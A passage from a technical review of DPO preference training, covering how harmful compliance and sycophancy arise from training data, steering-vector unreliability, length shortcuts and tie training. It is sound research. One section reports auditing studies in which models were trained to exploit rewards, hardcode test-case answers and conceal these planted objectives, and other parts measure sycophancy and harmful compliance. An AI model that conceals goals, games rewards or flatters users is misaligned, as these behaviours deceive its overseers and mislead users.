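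To capture this behavior in a vector, Xiao and Aranguri had another model write 8,000 harmful prompts and kept 150 that got harmful answers only from the DPO model and only with the added instruction. For each prompt, they ran a harmful answer from the DPO model and a harmless answer from the SFT model through the SFT model, averaged the layer 20 activations over each answer, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The behavior vector was the mean of these 150 differences. Adding it to the SFT model produced the behavior on prompts with a formatting instruction but had little effect on plain harmful requests, so the vector captured this particular failure and not a general willingness to do harm.

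They then represented every training pair in the same way, as the SFT model's activations on the chosen answer minus those on the rejected one, and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity with the behavior vector. The top pairs were mostly harmful requests whose answers had been labeled the wrong way round, with the compliant answer chosen and the refusal rejected.

The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after retraining from the SFT model on altered data. With unaltered data, it was 7.63%.

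| Change to the data | 3,000 pairs | 12,000 pairs | 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove pairs ranked highest by the vector | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 |
| Remove pairs that a model judge rated most toxic | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 |
| Remove random pairs | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 |
| Swap labels of pairs ranked highest by the vector | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Swap labels of random pairs | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |

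Removing 30,000 pairs, about 8 percent of the data, cut the behavior by 63 percent and left scores on math and instruction following unchanged. Swapping the labels on those pairs cut it by 78 percent, but part of that drop isn't specific to the pairs, since swapping 30,000 random labels cut it by about a third. The math score fell from 72.5 to about 68 after both swaps, so wrong labels probably weakened everything that DPO taught. The reported uncertainty reflects variation across test prompts but not across training runs. The results of the random removals, which range from 6.67 to 8.18, give a better idea of the noise.

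The model judge did better than the vector when only 3,000 pairs were removed, but the vector kept improving as more pairs were removed and cost about $30 to run, against $500 for the judge. Xiao and Aranguri also counted which models had written the chosen answers near the top of the ranking. Using a variant of the ranking, they dropped all data from the four most over-represented models, which lowered the rate to 1.17 percent.

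Verbosity appeared in the same data. Before choosing a behavior to study, the researchers compared vectors for hundreds of ordinary user prompts with vectors for training pairs and grouped the similar ones. One group showed the DPO model writing longer replies to greetings such as "Hi", and another showed it putting section titles in bold. They didn't retrain without those pairs, because each test takes a full DPO run and they considered harmful compliance more important. Retraining without them would be a natural fifth step in the sequence above. The experiment should include a simple baseline that removes the pairs with the largest length gaps, since length can be measured without activations.

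### A behavior that filtering did not remove

Harmful compliance came from a minority of badly labeled pairs. In August 2026, Blank and colleagues tried the same method on a behavior that did not come from such pairs. They used 1,000 factual questions and 11 forms of objection to measure how often a model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one when the user objected. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, this rate rose from 12 percent after SFT to 32 percent after DPO.

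Only 4 percent of the training pairs have several turns, and only 11 pairs involve a user correcting a fact, none of which has a sycophantic answer. Chosen and rejected answers agreed with the user about equally often. When just one answer in a pair endorsed a false claim by the user, that answer was chosen only 10.6 percent of the time, so the labels in those pairs discouraged endorsing false claims.

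Blank and colleagues used a behavior vector to rank about 260,000 pairs, but removing up to 60,000 of them hardly changed sycophancy. Under Olmo 3's usual settings, training on the 25,000 pairs that another method rated as most sycophantic had the same effect as training on 25,000 random pairs. Training on about 75,000 random pairs from the part of the data written by one large and one small model was enough to match the full DPO model's sycophancy rate. They estimate that a developer could discard over 70 percent of the dataset without reducing sycophancy. Removing 60,000 pairs could therefore reduce sycophancy only if those pairs held nearly all of the signal.

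A difference in procedure complicates the comparison. Xiao and Aranguri ran both answers through the SFT model, after finding that this worked better. Blank and colleagues ran the DPO model's answers through the DPO model, so their vector includes any shift that DPO caused on all text. In OLMo 2, the two models' activations on harmful answers had cosine similarities of 0.89 to 0.96, and even a similarity of 0.95 allows a shift about a third as long as the activations. A cleaner vector might have ranked the pairs better, but it would not explain why training on random subsets produced sycophancy so readily, which is the stronger evidence that the signal is in most of the data.

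The likely source is the choice of generators. If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is the log ratio of the two models' probabilities. DPO then pushes the trained model toward the first generator and away from the second, including in habits that don't appear in the pairs. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers here, was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the model that wrote the rejected ones. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, the trained model's sycophancy rate was 0.6 percent instead of 35 percent. Across 15 models trained on pairs from different generators, the log ratio of the generators' rates explained 76 percent of the variance in the trained model's rate.

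A length preference could resemble either case. A few thousand pairs in which a judge rewarded padding would be easy to find and remove. A length gap between two generators would appear in most pairs, so filtering would do little until it had removed most of the data. The sycophancy result also raises the possibility that a model trained on length-matched pairs would still pick up the habits of a generator that usually writes long answers. Nobody seems to have tested this.

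### Steering moves some answers the wrong way

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, added steering vectors to Llama 2 7B Chat and tested it on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behavior. Vectors built from each of seven kinds of prompt moved the model's answers in the intended direction on average, but answers to about a third of the individual questions moved the opposite way. That share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across datasets. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) also reports that vectors that helped on average harmed performance on a large portion of examples.

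This matters for the third step, which matches average lengths. A steered model could reach the DPO model's average by writing much longer answers to some prompts and shorter ones to others. If DPO lengthened different answers, the win rates would not be comparable. Comparing lengths prompt by prompt would show whether this happened.

Braun and colleagues found that steering vectors worked better when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and when activations with and without the behavior were well separated along the vector. A researcher can check both properties before steering. If lengthening a recipe and lengthening a proof change the activations in unrelated directions, no single vector will represent length well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) attributes the failures to behaviors whose representation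 is not linear enough for one direction to capture. The thesis also notes that strong steering can degrade the text. Degraded text would lower the steered model's win rate and make length seem less important to DPO's gain than it was.

### Other components can fill the gap

Suppose two parts of a network each lower the score of the end-of-answer marker, and either one is enough to keep answers long. Removing only one does not shorten answers, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that it has no role. But patching either part into the reference model lengthens that model's answers. A full test therefore needs patching in both directions. Replacing DPO activations with the reference model's tests which parts are necessary, and the reverse tests which are sufficient.

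The evidence for redundant pathways in preference models is indirect. Nadaf offers them only as a plausible explanation for why a component's contribution to the reward predicted so little about the effect of replacing it. The toxicity results are better evidence, since most of DPO's effect was spread over about half the network. A length preference spread that widely would survive the removal of any small group of neurons. Removing a direction at every layer is harder for the model to compensate for. Afterward, the researcher can train a new probe on the altered activations, and if it still predicts length, the removal was incomplete.

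### Directions for length and quality may overlap

Better answers tend to be longer, so the quality and length directions may not be at right angles. Suppose their cosine similarity is 0.5, and take a conflict pair whose better answer is 1 unit higher along the quality direction and 1 unit lower along the length direction. A pure quality learner has a margin of 1. Removing the length direction also removes part of the quality direction and raises the margin to 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The mixture's margin also rises in the table, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had relied on length.

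One could instead remove only the part of the length direction at right angles to quality. The quality learner's margin then stays at 1, as it should, but a pure length learner's margin goes from −1 to 0.5, which wrongly suggests that the model had some preference for quality. Neither choice is correct for both models because the two directions overlap. Reporting the range from both versions is more honest than picking one.

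The overlap between a length vector and a quality vector is also hard to measure. Braun and colleagues found that vectors for the same behavior had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86 depending on the prompts used to build them, yet steered about equally well. The similarity between length and quality vectors could vary as much with the choice of examples. Matching answers for length doesn't guarantee a pure quality direction either. The features that Nagilla and colleagues first took for good reasoning mostly tracked whether a solution was finished, and a length-matched set can still contain both finished and unfinished solutions.

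### Checking the tests on models with a planted preference

The size of these errors is easiest to judge on a model whose preference is already known. Researchers have built such models to test audits, in which investigators search for a behavior that someone else planted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example, "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit rewards and conceal that objective. They gave the model to four teams who didn't know the objective, and three teams found it. Researchers can't repeat such an audit with the same people, because they know the answer afterward.

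Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery, deference to mistaken users, or a bias against AI regulation. The researchers trained each behavior into the model using example conversations or documents describing the behavior, then trained the model not to admit to it. The agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behavior, and succeeded if any was right.

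With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised the rate to 58.0 percent by having a second model write many varied openings for the target to complete outside the chat format. Tools that used activations helped less. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, and a steering vector meant to make the model more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3 percent, partly because steered models admitted to faults they didn't have. On the models hardest to audit, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

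Activations could be more useful for studying a length preference than those numbers indicate. The investigator had to think of the behavior before it could test for it, and Sheshadri and colleagues found this to be the harder part. In one case, a sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator didn't connect them to the model's planted habit of hardcoding the answers to test cases. A researcher who already suspects length only has to confirm the hypothesis and measure the effect.

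None of the 14 behaviors involves length, and none was planted with DPO. A suitable test would label pairs by a formula, such as 0.6 times a quality score plus 0.4 times a length score, with both on the same scale. Researchers could train several DPO models with different weights and give them to a team that doesn't know the weights. This would show whether removal, steering and patching at least rank the models correctly by their reliance on length, and how much the estimates shift when quality and length scores are correlated. The planted preferences might still be too easy to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, whereas a preference learned from hundreds of thousands of mixed pairs may leave a much fainter trace.

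## Training data that break the link between length and quality

R-DPO and SamPO correct for one feature that the developer chose in advance. A developer can also change the training pairs so that length no longer helps predict which answer is better. The same change can weaken other shortcuts. This matters because a model that can no longer use length as a shortcut may start to rely on something else.

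### What a length correction can leave behind

Suppose that chosen answers exceed rejected ones by an average of 0.04 in length and 0.02 in number of headings, with each feature scaled so that its squared difference within a pair averages 1. Longer answers tend to have more headings, with a cross-moment of 0.6. If we leave quality out, the log-linear model from the section on preference data gives length a weight of 0.044 and headings a weight of −0.006, in units of 2/β. If a corrected loss then holds the weight on length at zero, the weight on headings rises to 0.020, so the correction creates a preference for headings.

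The correction still helps in this example, reducing the mean squared margin from the two features by about three-quarters. But a developer who checked only length would think the problem was gone.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Their main demonstration is the length-penalty experiment described earlier, in which shorter answers came with overconfidence and lower accuracy on trivia questions. They tested penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, with four runs of each. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the change, not reinforcement learning itself.

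This experiment did not use DPO. Lamparth and colleagues extend their theory to DPO's implicit reward, but a direct test would require training with R-DPO at several length penalties and measuring confidence and accuracy as well as response length.

They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the bias to another feature or went too far, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Estimating the reward's dependence on length from a set of answers and subtracting it makes that dependence zero on those answers by construction. But the trained model writes different answers, where the reward may depend on length and other features in different ways. It does help to measure several features, along with true quality, on the trained model's own answers. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on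 reducing such biases and found none that reported these measurements.

### Ties with balanced labels

Tie training, which Moya and colleagues proposed in 2026, adds ties, or pairs of equally good answers, to the ordinary preference pairs. The developer randomly marks one answer in each tie as chosen, then runs DPO with its usual loss on the mixture.

Labeling ties by coin flip teaches the model to rely less on length. Suppose the model gives the longer answer in a tie a margin of 1 over the shorter one. The loss is 0.31 if the coin favored the longer answer and 1.31 if it favored the shorter one, an average of 0.81. With a margin of zero, the loss would be 0.69 either way. The model therefore lowers its average loss by giving both answers the same implicit reward. Since the answers are equally good, it can only do that by putting less weight on the features that differ. Ties don't change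 the weight on quality, because quality contributes nothing to their margin.

In the log-linear model, ties add nothing to the average gap μ because the coin tosses cancel. They add to the matrix Σ only in the entries for shortcut features. If a is the share of ordinary pairs in the mixture, the equilibrium weights are:

θ = (2/β) · a · [ a·Σ + (1 − a)·Σ_tie ]⁻¹ · μ

If a quarter of the pairs in the earlier two-feature example are ties whose two responses differ in length as much as those in ordinary pairs, the length entry of Σ stays at 1, while its other entries and both gaps in μ shrink by a quarter. Solving the equations again gives weights of 0.043 for quality and 0.014 for length, in units of 2/β.

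| Training pairs | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Extra length that offsets one unit of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 0.040 | 0.020 | 2.0 |
| 25% ties, ordinary length differences | 0.043 | 0.014 | 3.1 |
| 50% ties, ordinary length differences | 0.046 | 0.009 | 5.3 |
| 25% ties, squared length differences five times as large | 0.047 | 0.006 | 7.6 |

The weight on quality rises because length had accounted for part of the reward for quality. In this example, at least, large length differences within ties have a larger effect than a larger number of ties. Moya and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data with ties like those in the last row, and the weights on shortcut features fell by about as much as the theory predicted.

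Ties reduce the weight only on features that differ between the tied answers. If the ties in the headings example differed only in length, adding many of them would drive the weight on length to zero and raise the weight on headings to 0.020, as the corrected loss did. A developer therefore needs ties whose answers differ in many ways. Moya and colleagues suggest editing a shortcut directly if it is known, making content-preserving edits to suspected shortcuts (verbosity, style, formatting) if it is not, and combining answers from different prompts if there are no suspects.

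Conflict pairs also weaken a length preference, and each one has a stronger effect than a tie. If the length part of a margin is 0.5, a conflict pair with a negligible quality difference pushes the length weight down about five times as hard as a tie does on average. If it is 3, the conflict pair pushes about twice as hard. The push from ties fades as the weight approaches zero, but conflict pairs keep pushing after it reaches zero, so too many of them will teach the model to prefer short answers. Building conflict pairs also requires knowing the shortcut beforehand, whereas a varied set of ties can weaken shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

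### Ties in the hotel experiment

Moya and colleagues added ties to their hotel experiment with Llama 3.2 1B, in which irrelevant attributes tracked the better hotel during training. For each tie, they paired two hotels of nearly equal value, gave one the most attractive irrelevant attributes and the other the least attractive, and labeled the pair at random. For comparison, they built low-contrast ties, in which the irrelevant attributes followed the small remaining difference in value. The table shows the percentage of test pairs in which the model chose the better hotel.

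| Training data | Irrelevant attributes track quality, as in training | Unrelated to quality | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92 | 74 | 64 |
| With 30% low-contrast ties | 91 | 82 | 77 |
| With 30% high-contrast ties | 92 | 83 | 87 |

The high-contrast ties raised accuracy on reversed pairs by 22 points without lowering it on pairs like those in training. A small share of ties may give much of the benefit. In a separate series of runs, raising the share of ties from zero to 10 percent added 11 points on the reversed pairs, and raising it from 10 to 50 percent added another 11.

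The model did better on reversed pairs than on pairs where the attributes were unrelated to quality. If the irrelevant attributes exactly mirror the difference in quality, they shrink every margin in proportion but can't change its sign, as long as they have less weight than quality. Unrelated attributes, however, will sometimes outweigh a small difference in quality. The 83 percent is therefore the better indication of how much the model still relied on irrelevant attributes, and it is nine points below the 92 percent.

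The effect of the low-contrast ties is harder to explain. Their irrelevant attributes barely differ, so in theory they should do little, yet they produced more than half of the gain on reversed pairs. Moya and colleagues attribute this to a weak regularizing effect of the random labels and small differences in quality. Longer training is another possible explanation. The models made one pass over the data, so adding enough ties to 5,000 ordinary pairs to make up 30 percent of the mix also meant about 43 percent more training steps, and a model can end up with a shortcut if training stops early. Training a model on ordinary pairs alone for the same number of steps would show how much the extra steps contributed.

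The simulated neural network from the section on preference data gives clearer support, because adding more ordinary pairs did not help it. When ties made up a quarter of the data, its accuracy on reversed pairs rose from about 25 to about 70 percent. Ties made little difference in small training sets, where most of the error came from having too few pairs.

### Choosing which ties to add

Two methods for training separate reward models also add comparisons between answers of similar quality. RRM, which trains robust reward models, gives its neutral pairs soft labels instead of random ones. Kim, Oh and Lee's *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2025) adds counterfactual comparisons that target length. Both methods keep many of the added pairs after filtering, which lengthens training. In October 2026, Moya and colleagues asked whether a small number of well-chosen ties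 could serve the same purpose.

A tie has no effect if the model already gives both answers the same implicit reward. If the rewards differ by a margin m, the update to the shortcut weights is proportional to tanh(m/2) times the difference in shortcut features, so it grows with the margin and then levels off. The best choice of ties would also account for each update's effect after the quality weights readjust. Moya and colleagues derive a score for this, called influence, but computing it requires a gradient for every tie and an estimate of the loss's curvature.

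To save computation, they also propose picking the ties with the largest absolute margin, which requires only the probabilities that the trained and reference models give to the two answers. They prove that this is the best rule that uses margins alone if the differences in shortcut features follow a normal distribution with the same correlations as in ordinary pairs. The expected benefit of a tie is then proportional to m·tanh(m/2), to a first approximation, so a tie with a margin of 2 should help about 12 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5.

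To use the rule, a developer trains a model on the ordinary pairs, scores a pool of candidate ties with it, and keeps the best ones. The developer then goes back to the original model and trains it on both the ordinary pairs and the selected ties. Moya and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.2 1B, 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. They used a new version of the hotel task in which the answer is the full profile of the recommended hotel, so the irrelevant attributes are part of the answer's text. To make a tie, they copied seven such attributes from another hotel into the better profile. For the emoji task, they deleted the emojis from the safe answer.

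With 500 ties chosen by margin, the model ranked 92.1 percent of reversed hotel pairs correctly, compared with 74.6 percent for 500 ties chosen at random. On the emoji task, the figures were 68.4 and 59.3 percent. On the hotel task, 300 ties chosen by margin worked better than 750 chosen at random. The influence score, which takes more compute, did about as well as the margin on hotels and worse on emojis.

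The mean squared margin on held-out ties, which measures shortcut reliance, also fell. On hotels it was 27.4 without ties, 5.1 with 500 random ties and 1.4 with 500 ties chosen by margin. With many ties, continuing to train a model that had already learned the shortcut through DPO worked less well than starting again. With the whole pool, continued training reached 80.2 percent on the reversed pairs, while a fresh start reached 95.3 percent. After continued training, the mean squared margin was 32.8, higher than before the model saw any ties. The model chose better hotels more often but was at least as sensitive to the irrelevant attributes as before.

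Choosing by margin could backfire on natural text. The ties in these experiments were constructed to be equal or very nearly equal in quality, but a pool collected from annotators would contain some pairs that aren't really equal. A good model gives those pairs large margins because their quality differs. Suppose 10 percent of a pool are false ties, and their margins are typically twice as large as those of true ties. If both sets of margins are normally distributed, false ties will make up about 37 percent of the top tenth of the pool. The random labels on those pairs would train the model to give less weight to quality.

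Both studies of ties also score language models on a choice between two given options, so they don't show how ties affect the length or style of the answers a model writes itself. According to the argument about reward bias substitution, a developer has to check the length and style of those answers.

### When the judge of equality shares the bias

The main objection to tie training is that a person or model has to judge which answers are equally good. If that judge is biased toward long answers, the longer answer in a supposed tie will be slightly worse, because the judge gave it credit for length.

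Moya and colleagues concede that it is hard to verify that two responses are exactly equal in quality, because annotators are noisy and reward models imperfect. They argue that ties need not be exact, as long as differences in quality are small compared with differences in shortcut features. They simulated ties in which the squared quality differences averaged 0.1 and the squared shortcut differences averaged 5, and the shortcut weights still fell about as predicted. This answers the worry about random errors, but the errors of a judge who likes length all favor longer responses. The log-linear model can show the effect of those errors.

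Suppose the judge values one unit of length as much as b units of quality. In a pair that this judge calls a tie, the longer answer is worse by b for each extra unit of length. Training on such pairs with random labels pushes their margins toward zero, and the margin is zero when the weight on length is b times the weight on quality. The ties therefore pull the model toward the judge's own exchange rate. In the two-feature example, where the weight on length starts at half the weight on quality, 25 percent ties have these effects:

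| Judge's value of length, b | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no bias) | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| 0.2 | 0.042 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 0.8 | 0.037 | 0.024 |

Tie training improves the model if the judge is less biased toward length than the model is, changes nothing if their biases are equal, and makes the model worse if the judge is more biased. It can therefore correct wrong generalization but not wrong labels. It can reduce any reliance on length that the model has picked up beyond the judge's own, for example because of early stopping or a poor measure of quality, but it can't make the model less biased than the judge.

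This requirement is easier to meet than it sounds, because the judge of the ties doesn't have to be the one who labeled the ordinary pairs. If a fairly small number of ties is enough, as the hotel results suggest, a developer can have careful experts check each one. Balanced labels also make the judge's task easier. A judge with a slight preference for length who has to choose between two nearly equal answers will tend to pick the longer one, and each such label teaches the model that bias directly. With balanced labels, the judge only has to say that the answers are about equal, and the winner is chosen at random. If the judge has no preference about another shortcut, such as emojis, the ties will weaken that shortcut regardless of the judge's preference about length.

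For length in particular, what counts as a tie depends partly on values. Someone who thinks padding makes an answer worse should treat a padded answer and its original as a conflict pair, not a tie, with the original as the chosen answer.

### Reversing the pairs that differ only in style

Some datasets already contain many ties, labeled in a consistent and misleading way. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) study such a case in *Style-Debiased DPO*. They want a model to answer questions about documents it has learned through continued pretraining (further training on text about those documents). To correct the model's mistakes, they run DPO with a reference answer as the chosen answer and the model's own answer to the same question as the rejected one. But in one of their datasets, about two-thirds of the model's own answers were already correct but were still labeled as rejected.

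In one pair, both answers say that a character in a story finds the Chrysler Building hollow and meaningless without living people. The reference answer has 76 words, the model's answer has 116, and a second version of the model's answer, written without multiple-choice options, has 253. DPO on pairs like this lowers the probability of a correct answer because it is longer and worded differently.

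Yamamoto and Kawahara have a language model score the factual accuracy of each rejected answer. If the rejected answer is wrong, they train on the pair as usual. If it is right, they swap the labels, so that the model's own answer becomes the chosen one, and multiply the pair's loss by p/(1 − p), where p is the share of pairs with a wrong rejected answer.

Suppose 100 of 300 pairs are ordinary pairs with a wrong rejected answer and the other 200 are swapped, so p is one-third and each swapped pair has a weight of 0.5. If every pair has the same difference in style, the ordinary pairs push the model toward the reference style with a total strength of 100, and the swapped pairs push it the other way with a strength of 200 × 0.5 = 100, so the two cancel. The ordinary pairs' push toward correct facts remains, because the answers in each swapped pair agree on the facts. The cancellation is exact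 only for the first update, when all margins are zero.

Swapping at first made the model repeat the same sentence until it reached the length limit. Every reference answer ends with a short final line and the end-of-answer marker, so training against the reference answer in two-thirds of the pairs made the model less likely to stop. Yamamoto and Kawahara fixed this by leaving the marker out of the sums of log-probabilities.

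The test used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Llama 3 8B Instruct had to answer them from memory, after continued pretraining on text about the 265 articles. The table gives the best accuracy each method reached during training.

| Training after continued pretraining | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.2% |
| DPO, settings of the original DPO work | 52.8% |
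| DPO, best settings found | 56.5% |
| SamPO | 57.3% |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.2% |

SamPO corrects only for length, so its result suggests that length explains part of DPO's failure and other differences in style explain more. But three runs of style-debiased DPO with different random seeds averaged 58.6 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.75, so its lead over SamPO's single result could be due to chance. At the end of training, the two methods were only 0.7 points apart.

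The advantage over ordinary DPO is better supported, at between 1.5 and 3.8 points at each of three learning rates, but whether it comes from swapping the labels is less clear. Yamamoto and Kawahara report that accuracy fell from 59.2 to 55.8 percent when they dropped the pairs with correct rejected answers, leaving nothing to swap. However, the run without those pairs used twice the learning rate of the 59.2 percent run. At that higher rate, the method with swapped pairs reached 56.6 percent, only 0.8 points more than without them.

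After training, the SamPO model's answers shrank to two words naming the chosen option, while the style-debiased model wrote about 200 words and gave its reasons before answering. Before preference training, the model had tended to leave out its reasoning. The effect of style evidently did not cancel throughout training, and writing out the reasons first may partly explain why accuracy improved.

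A second test showed a much larger difference. It asked about facts that change over time, such as which team a player belonged to in a given period. The model answered 88.5 percent of the questions correctly after continued pretraining, 73.8 percent after ordinary DPO and 98.2 percent after style-debiased DPO. Because 85 percent of the rejected answers were correct, ordinary DPO was mostly training the model against facts it had already learned. The ranking was the same for two other base models, though each result comes from a single run.

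Randomly labeled ties leave the average style gap in the ordinary pairs unchanged but penalize the model for using it, while ties with swapped labels cancel the gap. Canceling can overcorrect because, as the section on preference data explained, length gets a negative weight if better answers tend to be longer and the average length gap is zero. If the labels on the 25 percent of pairs that are ties in the two-feature example brought the overall length gap to zero, the equilibrium weight on length would go from 0.020 to −0.023, and the model would prefer short answers about as strongly as it had preferred long ones.

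Yamamoto and Kawahara acknowledge that their method does not remove this effect, and they rely on a low learning rate and limited training to keep the model close to its starting point. They also assume that the difference in style is the same in every pair. This is plausible when all the chosen answers follow one template and one model writes all the rejected ones, but not when the dataset has many sources. Labeling pairs at random does not require this assumption. No study has yet directly compared the two ways of labeling on the same pairs.
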